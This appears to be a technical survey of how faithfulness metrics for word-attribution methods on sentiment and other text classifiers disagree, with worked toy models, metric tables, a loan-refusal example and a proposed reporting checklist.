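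| Score | BERT, SST | BERT, IMDb | BERT, AG News | CNN, SST | CNN, IMDb | CNN, AG News | Classifier runs per IMDb review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4% | 80.4% | 74.2% | 71.4% | 73.5% | 81.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0% | 79.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 75.9% | 75.8% | 68.3% | 72.4% | 77.1% | 75.1% | 193 |
| Single-word correlation | 65.5% | 68.1% | 67.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 193 |
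| Flip score | 65.2% | 72.0% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 70.7% | 57.6% | 79 |
| Top-word flip | 14.8% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 17.3% | 9.3% | 4.8% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest average diagnosticity for both classifiers and need only five runs of the classifier. But in about a quarter of the comparisons, random numbers did at least as well on these two scores as a method's attributions. A single text is therefore weak evidence about a method. This applies to the cop-story sentence, where LIME came last on sufficiency and first on the flip score with the CNN as the classifier.

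The top-word flip's low diagnosticity makes it look worse than it is. Removing one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both attributions usually get the same result. Diagnosticity doesn't count a tie as a preference, so a metric that ties on most texts must score below 50%.

Single-word correlation is effectively a local fidelity score, equivalent to the faithfulness correlation of Bhatt and colleagues with sets of one word. By Chan and colleagues' formula, occlusion always gets a perfect correlation, because its attributions are exactly the effects of removing single words. If the experiment followed that formula, occlusion won all its comparisons, which were about a sixth of the total. The other five methods must then have won only about 59% of theirs on SST and 62% on IMDb with BERT. Some of this shortfall is expected, since the L2 norm discards signs.

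Diagnosticity rests on the assumption that each method is more faithful than random numbers. Chan and colleagues prove that if this is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. But ε may not be small, because Mariotti and colleagues found that gradients reduced by the mean did no better than chance on stitched reviews. If the same were true here, half of the comparisons with that method would have the wrong answer marked as correct, and even a perfect metric would score only about 92%. The average diagnosticity for BERT is 76.7% for comprehensiveness, 73.6% for sufficiency and 73.3% for monotonicity, so an error of about 8 points could change their order.

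Beating random numbers is also an easy test, and a score could pass it every time but still rank LIME and SHAP in the wrong order.

### Hard and soft scores rank methods differently

Zhao and Aletras also used diagnosticity to support their soft scores, which hide each word in proportion to its attribution. Averaged over four tasks, diagnosticity was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for the hard version. For sufficiency, it was 0.462 for the soft version and 0.349 for the hard one.

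Most of that gain came from text other than sentiment data. On SST, the only sentiment dataset, the soft version raised comprehensiveness from 0.409 to 0.431 and sufficiency from 0.384 to 0.467, but neither difference was statistically significant. The largest gain in comprehensiveness was on abstracts of medical trials, from 0.315 to 0.628.

All four figures for SST are below 0.5, whereas Chan and colleagues found 75% for comprehensiveness with BERT on the same dataset. The two studies used different attribution methods. Zhao and Aletras tested attention weights, gradients and DeepLift, among others, but not LIME or occlusion. DeepLift compares the network's internal activations with those for a neutral input. Zhao and Aletras also counted any rise in s as a fall of zero, so an attribution and the random numbers it is compared with can tie at zero. A figure below 0.5 therefore doesn't prove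 that random numbers tend to score better than attributions.

The win rates also rank the attribution methods themselves, by how often each beats random numbers.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.404 | 0.525 | 0.400 | 0.479 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.405 | 0.514 | 0.383 | 0.480 |
| Gradient times input | 0.358 | 0.526 | 0.300 | 0.444 |
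| Integrated gradients | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.368 | 0.467 |
| DeepLift | 0.372 | 0.561 | 0.294 | 0.441 |

The hard and soft versions of sufficiency rank the five methods almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.9. The two versions of comprehensiveness nearly reverse the order, with a correlation of −0.8. DeepLift rises from fourth to first, and integrated gradients falls from first to fourth. Soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness disagree even more, at −0.9. The exact correlations mean little, because several of the win rates behind these rankings differ by only about 0.01 and all are averages over four tasks. But choosing between two versions of comprehensiveness can matter as much as choosing between two families of metric.

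On SST, gradient times input did better than random attribution scores on hard and soft comprehensiveness and on soft sufficiency. It did worse on hard sufficiency, with 0.743 against 0.787 for the random scores.

The soft scores' higher diagnosticity may come partly from how much text is kept or removed, rather than which words. In a news article that Zhao and Aletras discuss, integrated gradients gave all the words similar numbers. The hard scores barely differed between integrated gradients and random numbers, but soft comprehensiveness was 0.997 for integrated gradients and 0.003 for random numbers, and soft sufficiency was 0.962 and 0.315. Zhao and Aletras see this as an advantage of using the whole attribution. But if the similar numbers were all high, the amount of text kept or removed could produce the same results by itself. Huang and Chan later measured this bias on IMDb.

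### A test with a known order on tabular data

The correct order of the attributions was not known in advance in any of these experiments on reviews. Barr and colleagues created a known order for tabular data by taking the true explanations of a logistic regression and shuffling a growing share of them among the rows. A valid metric's score should get steadily worse as that share increases.

The experiments tested three metrics on explanations with increasing numbers of wrong rows. An ablation score, which perturbs features in order of importance and tracks the model's performance, declined steadily, as it should. A score that measures the change in output after perturbing the top k features did not decline steadily. The third metric, which compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with that of other sets, hardly changed until half the rows were wrong.

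The rankings on real data showed little consensus. They compared integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, each with four baselines, along with random explanations. The result was the same with Spearman's and Kendall's correlation.

Part of the disagreement came from settings within a single metric. On the spam data, the best baseline for integrated gradients depended on k, the number of top features perturbed. Examples from the opposite class were best for k up to 11, a sample of the training data was best from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature was best for larger k. On reviews, rankings based on comprehensiveness at a single k also depend on the k chosen.

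The ablation and top-k scores disagree even though both are deletion metrics that perturb the highest-ranked features. In contrast to the sentiment data, this result shows that metrics can disagree without long texts, repeated praise or a transformer.

### Language models as classifiers

Most of the classifiers in these experiments are small by current standards, and there is less evidence about large language models that label reviews. Leemann and colleagues trained BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, and Mamba, a non-transformer with 2.8 billion, to classify Yelp reviews. They tested how well SLALOM's scores separated the words people had marked as important from the rest. The product wv scored 0.740 for BLOOM and 0.535 for Mamba, where 0.5 is chance. This test measures plausibility, so it doesn't show whether the explanations describe the models correctly.

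They also asked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini to label film reviews with a 0 or a 1 and fitted SLALOM to the probabilities of those answers, using 500 altered texts. They presented the results as highlighted reviews, without deletion or fidelity scores. Huang and Chan, using Llama, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, using Gemma, did rank attribution methods for sentiment, but only by deletion scores.

Kang and colleagues measured both kinds of score for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but on question answering rather than sentiment. When they masked words in passages of 64 to 127 words, LIME's R² was 0.30, compared with 0.66 when it explained DistilBERT on reviews of the same length. SPEX reached 0.51 on the passages. It also beat every other method on the removal test for passages of 32 to 63 words, while on reviews of that length it had only matched the best of them. Attributions that give each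 word a single number may therefore be much less accurate for language models that have to combine several facts, but sentiment is a simpler task and may not show the same drop.

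## Why the rankings reverse and how to choose a score

The experiments on film reviews don't show whether scores disagree because of noise or would disagree even with perfect measurements. Shanklin and colleagues partly answered this by proving that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. The proof uses exact outputs from one small model, so it involves no sampling error.

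### Four words and three winners

The model in the proof has four unnamed features, which can stand for the words of an invented review, "Surprisingly smart, funny, witty". The score s is 20 for the full review and 0 for an empty text or any single word alone. Dividing everything by 20 turns s into a probability without changing any ranking. Removing "surprisingly" from the full review lowers s by 12, removing "smart" lowers it by 3, "funny" by 2 and "witty" by 1. The next table shows the effect of removing two words.

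| Words removed | Words left | s | Actual fall | Sum of the two single-word falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surprisingly, smart | funny, witty | 6 | 14 | 15 |
| smart, funny | surprisingly, witty | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| funny, witty | surprisingly, smart | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| surprisingly, witty | smart, funny | 7 | 13 | 13 |

The proof compares three attributions. Infidelity tests them by removing one word at a time, with each of the four words equally likely to be removed. Sufficiency keeps only each attribution's top two words, and comprehensiveness removes them.

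| Attribution | Values for the four words, in order | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins on one score. Infidelity and comprehensiveness rank all three in exactly opposite orders.

A has zero infidelity because its values are the falls in s when each word is removed alone. It does badly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency because "funny" and "witty" can substitute for each other. Removing either one lowers s only a little, so A ranks both low, but removing both lowers s by 19. C ranks these two words highest and therefore does best on comprehensiveness. A's top two words are "surprisingly" and "smart", and s is only 1 when just those two are kept, so A comes last on sufficiency.

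B and C swap places for a different reason. B's pair, "smart" and "funny", scores 7 alone and C's scores 6, so B narrowly leads on sufficiency. But removing B's pair leaves "surprisingly" and "witty", which score 5, while removing C's pair leaves a score of 1, so C leads on comprehensiveness. This kind of reversal requires interactions between the kept words and the removed ones. Without such interactions, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of any set of words would add up to the difference between the scores of the full and empty texts, here 20, so doing better on one would mean doing better on the other. In this model the two add up to 28 for B's pair and 33 for C's.

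The conflict remains when infidelity is tested on pairs of words. On the four two-word removals in the first table, infidelity is about 89 for A, 107 for C and 113 for B. B and C swap places, but A still ranks first. The conflict also doesn't depend on mixed evidence, because adding a word to a text never lowers s in this model.

### An additive classifier

If instead removing word i always lowers s by the same amount wᵢ, whatever other words are present, no attribution beats w on any of the scores. It has zero infidelity in every neighbourhood, and ranking the words by w gives the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every k.

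*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves the corresponding result for the area under the curve as features change one at a time. The result also holds for increasing functions of additive models, such as the probability from a logistic regression. The log-odds weights therefore still give the best deletion order for the probability, although they no longer predict its changes exactly. When features interact, even sorting them by their exact Shapley values may not give the best order.

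One order of features is best however many features are kept, provided that the best n features to keep are always among the best n + 1. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) use this condition, which is weaker than additivity, in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*.

Faithfulness and local fidelity metrics can agree on the best attribution but rank imperfect ones differently. For example, an additive classifier might give the words in the invented review "Tense, stylish, superbly acted" the weights w = (0.20, 0.10, 0.09, 0.01). One imperfect attribution is 10w. Another is w with a little noise, (0.20, 0.09, 0.10, 0.01), which swaps the weights of "stylish" and "superbly".

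| Score | 10w | Noisy w | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, one word removed | 1.18 | 0.00005 | Noisy w |
| Faithfulness correlation, two words removed | 1 | 0.995 | 10w |
| Comprehensiveness, top two words | 0.30 | 0.29 | 10w |
| Sufficiency, top two words | 0.10 | 0.11 | 10w |
| AOPC | 0.323 | 0.320 | 10w |

Infidelity scores 10w poorly because it predicts falls ten times too large. Overstating every word by just 6% would be enough to lose to the noisy attribution. The other scores ignore scale and penalise only the noisy attribution's swap, which lowers its score very little because the two words matter almost equally. Faithfulness correlation is a local fidelity score, but it gives the same ranking as the deletion scores, so the disagreement here depends on whether a score tests the size of the numbers rather than on which family it belongs to.

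In an additive classifier, accurate attributions guarantee a good deletion score. If no word's attribution is off by more than δ, the comprehensiveness of the k top-ranked words is at most 2kδ below the best possible. This is because the errors can overstate the total effect of the chosen words by at most kδ and understate that of the best words by at most kδ. For the noisy attribution, the limit is 0.04 and the actual loss is 0.01. The reverse doesn't hold, since 10w has perfect deletion scores but very inaccurate values.

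### A guarantee that runs one way

A similar one-way link exists for models with interactions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) studies linear explanations that have at most k non-zero coefficients, including the intercept, and match the model's output exactly at the original input. Each feature is +1 or −1, and the model's output f lies between −1 and 1. Altered inputs z come from a neighbourhood in which each feature flips independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), so a larger σ keeps them closer to the original.

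They compare two errors, both measured as a quarter of a squared difference. The fidelity error F is the average gap between the explanation's prediction and f(z). The relevance error R is the average gap between f(z) and the original output, but only over inputs for which the explanation predicts the same output as for the original. If the coefficients can't cancel one another, these are the inputs that keep every feature the explanation names. R is then much like sufficiency, with the remaining features varied at random instead of removed. The result is

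R ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F.

The bound holds because the explanation predicts the original output on the inputs that count towards R, so its prediction error there equals the change in the model's output. Those inputs therefore contribute R times their total probability to F, and the other inputs contribute at least zero. Their total probability is at least the chance that none of the k named features flips, which is (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k), so R is at most F(1 + e^(−σ))^k.

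For k = 5, the factor is 4.8 when 27% of the features flip on average, 1.9 at 12% and 1.3 at 5%. It grows quickly with k. At a flip rate of 12%, the factor is 11 for an explanation with 19 non-zero coefficients and about three trillion for one with 227. The guarantee is useful for a short list of words but not for a SHAP attribution of a whole IMDb review.

The bound is consistent with the four-word case, in which A had zero infidelity and the worst sufficiency. The infidelity test in that case removed only single words, but this neighbourhood includes every combination, so infidelity measured over it would include A's large error on "funny" and "witty".

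The converse fails because R doesn't measure what happens when a named word changes. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "superb" is present and −1 if it is missing, while an explanation predicts 1 and −19 for the same cases. Keeping "superb" fixes the output, so the relevance error is zero. But if "superb" is missing 12% of the time, the fidelity error is 9.7, while predictions within the model's range would have an error of at most 1.

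A low fidelity error therefore certifies an explanation but doesn't show that it is better than others. In experiments by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods but consistently had a higher relevance error. LIME has more freedom to fit the neighbourhood because it doesn't have to match the model at the original input, which is also why the bound doesn't apply to it.

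### Different claims or poor instruments

Shanklin and colleagues describe each score by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. They express eight published scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The scores fall into three groups according to the claim each one tests.

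| Claim read into the attribution | Scores that test it |
|---|---|
| Its values predict or track changes in s | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Changing the top-ranked features changes s | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
| The top-ranked features are enough, or the others hardly matter | Sufficiency, insertion score, prediction gap on unimportant features |

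The two prediction gaps add noise to the features in question and average the absolute change in s.

Scores may disagree because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. Researchers may instead share an idea too vague to fix a single test, so each score makes it precise in a different way. Or the scores may all measure the same quantity, each with its own errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the vague shared idea best explains the differences among these eight scores. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs, but nothing in an attribution specifies how to read it. In their view, the intended use has to determine how to read the attribution, and therefore which score to use.

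Other researchers question whether the scores themselves are reliable. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular metrics correlated weakly with each other and depended strongly on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented. The usual remedies are to drop scores that fail a sanity test or to combine several scores.

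The four-word model is good evidence that the scores test different claims, because its outputs are exact and better measurement could not make the three scores agree. Hama and colleagues describe a similar conflict for images, in which two tests give different but correct results. An insertion test that starts from a blurred picture may show that a classification depends on many pixels. A deletion test that swaps in pixels from an adversarial image may show that only a few have to change, because the adversarial image differs from the original in a few pixels but gets a different label.

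Other disagreements come from measurement error. Estimating infidelity from ten samples, Captum's default, can cause them, and drawing more samples resolves them. Soft sufficiency is also biased towards attributions that keep more of the text, which is a fault however the attribution is interpreted.

Diagnosticity can reveal such faults, but its result has to be interpreted in light of what the attribution is supposed to claim, so that claim must be chosen first. In the additive example, suppose we presume that 10w is faithful and compare it with random numbers between 0 and 1. The random numbers have an infidelity of at most 0.81, against 1.18 for 10w, so infidelity ranks them above 10w every time and has a diagnosticity of zero. Comprehensiveness never ranks them above 10w. If users read the attribution as an order of importance, infidelity is a very poor score. If they read it as a set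 of predictions, infidelity ranks the two correctly, and the mistake was to presume that 10w is faithful.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from each explanation and uses R² to measure how well it matches the model on new data. Within a single dataset, model and data split, this score had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with infidelity and 0.45 with faithfulness correlation. These are the relevant figures for choosing a method, and they are moderate. The metrics may measure different but overlapping properties, or they may be noisy measures of the same one. Across all datasets and models together, the correlations were 0.12 with infidelity and 0.63 with faithfulness correlation. The low figure for infidelity may come from its units, which vary with the model's output.

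Both views can hold at once, as with the choice of how to remove words. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that deletion and insertion rankings depend strongly on what replaces the removed features. If a user wants to know what happens when an editor cuts a word, cutting the word is the right test, and masking it tests something else. If the user wants to know how much the classifier relied on the word's information, cutting, masking and rewriting all measure the same thing imperfectly. It then makes sense to look for the method with the least error, for example the one that produces the fewest unnatural texts.

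Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for disagreements between attribution methods that also works for scores. The first step is to check that both scores use the same output and the same units of text. The second is to compare their baselines and ways of removing words, and the third is to rerun each score with many more samples. Any disagreement that remains reflects different claims, and more computation won't resolve it.

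A combined ranking still depends on which scores the researcher includes. If we add up each attribution's ranks in the four-word case, B comes first with 5 points, followed by C with 6 and A with 7, although only sufficiency ranks B first. AOPC is 16.5 for A, 15.25 for C and 14.5 for B, so adding it as a fourth score gives all three attributions 8 points. Including several similar scores also gives more weight to the one claim they all test.

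### A loan refusal with several correct answers

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on loan refusals, where the law partly defines the purpose of an explanation. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values, measured against the profile of an approved applicant.

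In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for the short history and heavy credit use, 3 for the missed payments and 2.5 for the recent applications, so a notice that lists two reasons will give the missed payments and the recent applications. The deletion scores can be calculated from the same numbers.

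| Two reasons named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Largest fall from correcting one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, recent applications | 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Short history, missed payments | 7 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Short history, heavy credit use | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

The notice based on Shapley values scores best on sufficiency, while naming missed payments with either of the two interacting factors, short history and heavy credit use, scores best on comprehensiveness. Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one separately puts short history and heavy credit use at the top, although that pair has the worst comprehensiveness. No single ranking is best for every number of factors, because the best two to keep are missed payments and recent applications, but the best three are missed payments, short history and heavy credit use.

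One legal purpose of these notices is to help applicants find errors. This purpose rules out some choices but doesn't determine the best one. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, but the Shapley notice wouldn't prompt the applicant to check it. This is a reason to test single corrections. But if the penalty applied when either factor was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, so testing single corrections would identify neither.

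It is more helpful for choosing the baseline. A notice should explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved, and one of the regulator's examples compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo illustration used a stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

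If the intended use determines the choice of score, a developer can wait for the results and then pick a use that favors their preferred method. When four scores produce four rankings, they can usually find such a use. Naming the use and the score before computing anything prevents this.

### Matching the score to the use

Deletion scores are the natural choice for finding the words that drive a label, because the user needs a set of words rather than a prediction of the classifier's output. Comprehensiveness tests whether the classifier needed those words, and sufficiency tests whether they were enough on their own. If readers will see five highlighted words, k, the number of top-ranked words being tested, should be five. If the two scores rank the methods very differently, the text may contain words that can substitute for each other, such as "funny" and "witty".

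The evaluator should also check whether a method was fitted to the chosen score. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce attributions that maximise the area under the insertion curve, which tracks the classifier's output as features are restored in order of importance. As expected, their method did well on that measure for image classifiers. It also did well on other tests, which are better evidence because the method was not fitted to them.

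To judge how well attributions predict the effect of an edit, an evaluator should use infidelity or R² on the edits people will actually make. If a moderator will delete one word, the test should use single deletions, for which occlusion gives the exact change in s by definition. If several words will change at once, the neighbourhood should include such changes, and if people will substitute synonyms, the test should use replacements instead of deletions. The evaluator shouldn't rescale the attributions first, because the size of the effect matters.

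An attribution may be unnecessary for checking a known shortcut. If developers suspect that the word "cop" makes reviews look positive to the classifier, they can measure the effect directly by removing or replacing the word in a few hundred reviews. Attributions are more useful when nobody knows which word is responsible, and the best way to choose a method is then to test the candidates with planted cues. The main limitation Sarpong and Commey list for this test is that the planted cue has to match the suspected problem. A method that finds single tokens may miss a cue made of two, as the L2 norm of the gradient did on the LSTM.

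| Use | Score | Important setting | What the score can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find words the label needs | Comprehensiveness or flip score | Number of words shown to the user | Whether the values are accurate |
| Find words that are enough for the label | Sufficiency | Way of removing the other words | Whether the classifier needed these words |
| Predict an edit's effect | Infidelity or R², without rescaling | Neighbourhood of realistic edits | Whether the top few words are in the right order |
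| Find an unknown shortcut | Precision on a planted cue | Type of cue | Whether the other words' scores are right |

Some users need more than one of these properties. A moderator, for example, might want a short list of words and a reliable prediction of what deleting them will do. For a short explanation that matches the model at the original text, fidelity error is a cautious first test because, by the bound from Koriche and colleagues, a low value also limits the relevance error. If the value is high, the list may still be good, so the evaluator should then measure sufficiency directly.

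### What a study should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It asks for:

- the model and the output to be explained
- the features, and any change made to the attribution values before display
- the baseline
- the value function or the distribution of altered inputs
- the path or sampling design
- the mathematical guarantees that the method satisfies
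- the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty
- a sanity check, such as whether the attribution changes when the model's weights are random
- at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, which measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly
- the known failure modes that may apply.

Most of these items describe how a method computed an attribution, but a ranking also depends on how the researcher scored that attribution. The two steps can use different settings. For instance, LIME may delete half the words to fit its surrogate, while the test masks a tenth of them. A study should therefore state the scoring settings separately. The entries below are an invented example for film reviews.

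| What to state about the score | Example |
|---|---|
| Output type | Difference between the "positive" and "negative" logits |
| Units and signs | Whole words, with token values added up and signs kept |
| Neighbourhood | Each word removed with probability 0.1, in 1,000 new samples per review |
| Removal operator | Mask token |
| Set sizes for deletion scores | Top 1, 5, 10 and 20% of words |
| Scale | Original values, with no refitting |
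| Norm for explanation error | L2 distance from the best linear fit in the same neighbourhood |
| Reference scores | Infidelity of a blank attribution and comprehensiveness of a random order |

The checklist omits the norm and reference scores, though both matter. One of Sarpong and Commey's worked examples reports an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise for a credit-risk model, but a reader can't tell whether that is good without knowing what a blank attribution would score. The checklist also requires only one faithfulness metric, although Sarpong and Commey advise using several and reporting where the metrics disagree. Their advice is better for any study that ranks methods, because one metric can't reveal a reversal.

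Software influences which scores people report. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for comparing eight attribution methods on text classifiers. Its four faithfulness scores are soft sufficiency, soft comprehensiveness and two curves that track the model's performance as the top-ranked tokens are removed. All four are deletion scores, so the toolkit can't test whether an attribution predicts how much the model's output will change. Captum offers infidelity and a sensitivity measure but no built-in benchmark. Sarpong and Commey recommend another toolkit, Quantus, for computing scores from both families, although Dhaini and colleagues note that it has no metrics designed for text.

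Dhaini and colleagues left out ordinary sufficiency and comprehensiveness because earlier work had found that removing whole tokens gives inaccurate results. But the two performance curves also drop or mask whole tokens, so the same objection seems to apply to them. Lower soft sufficiency is better in the toolkit, whereas higher is better in the normalized version that Zhao and Aletras introduced. Readers therefore need to check which direction is better before comparing results across studies.

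On 2,000 film reviews, with a classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness overall, particularly on the soft scores. Integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP agreed best with the passages people marked. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that users should choose a method by the property they need most. The same applies within faithfulness, since DeepLIFT's lead shows that it picks out influential tokens but not that its attribution values would predict the effect of an edit.
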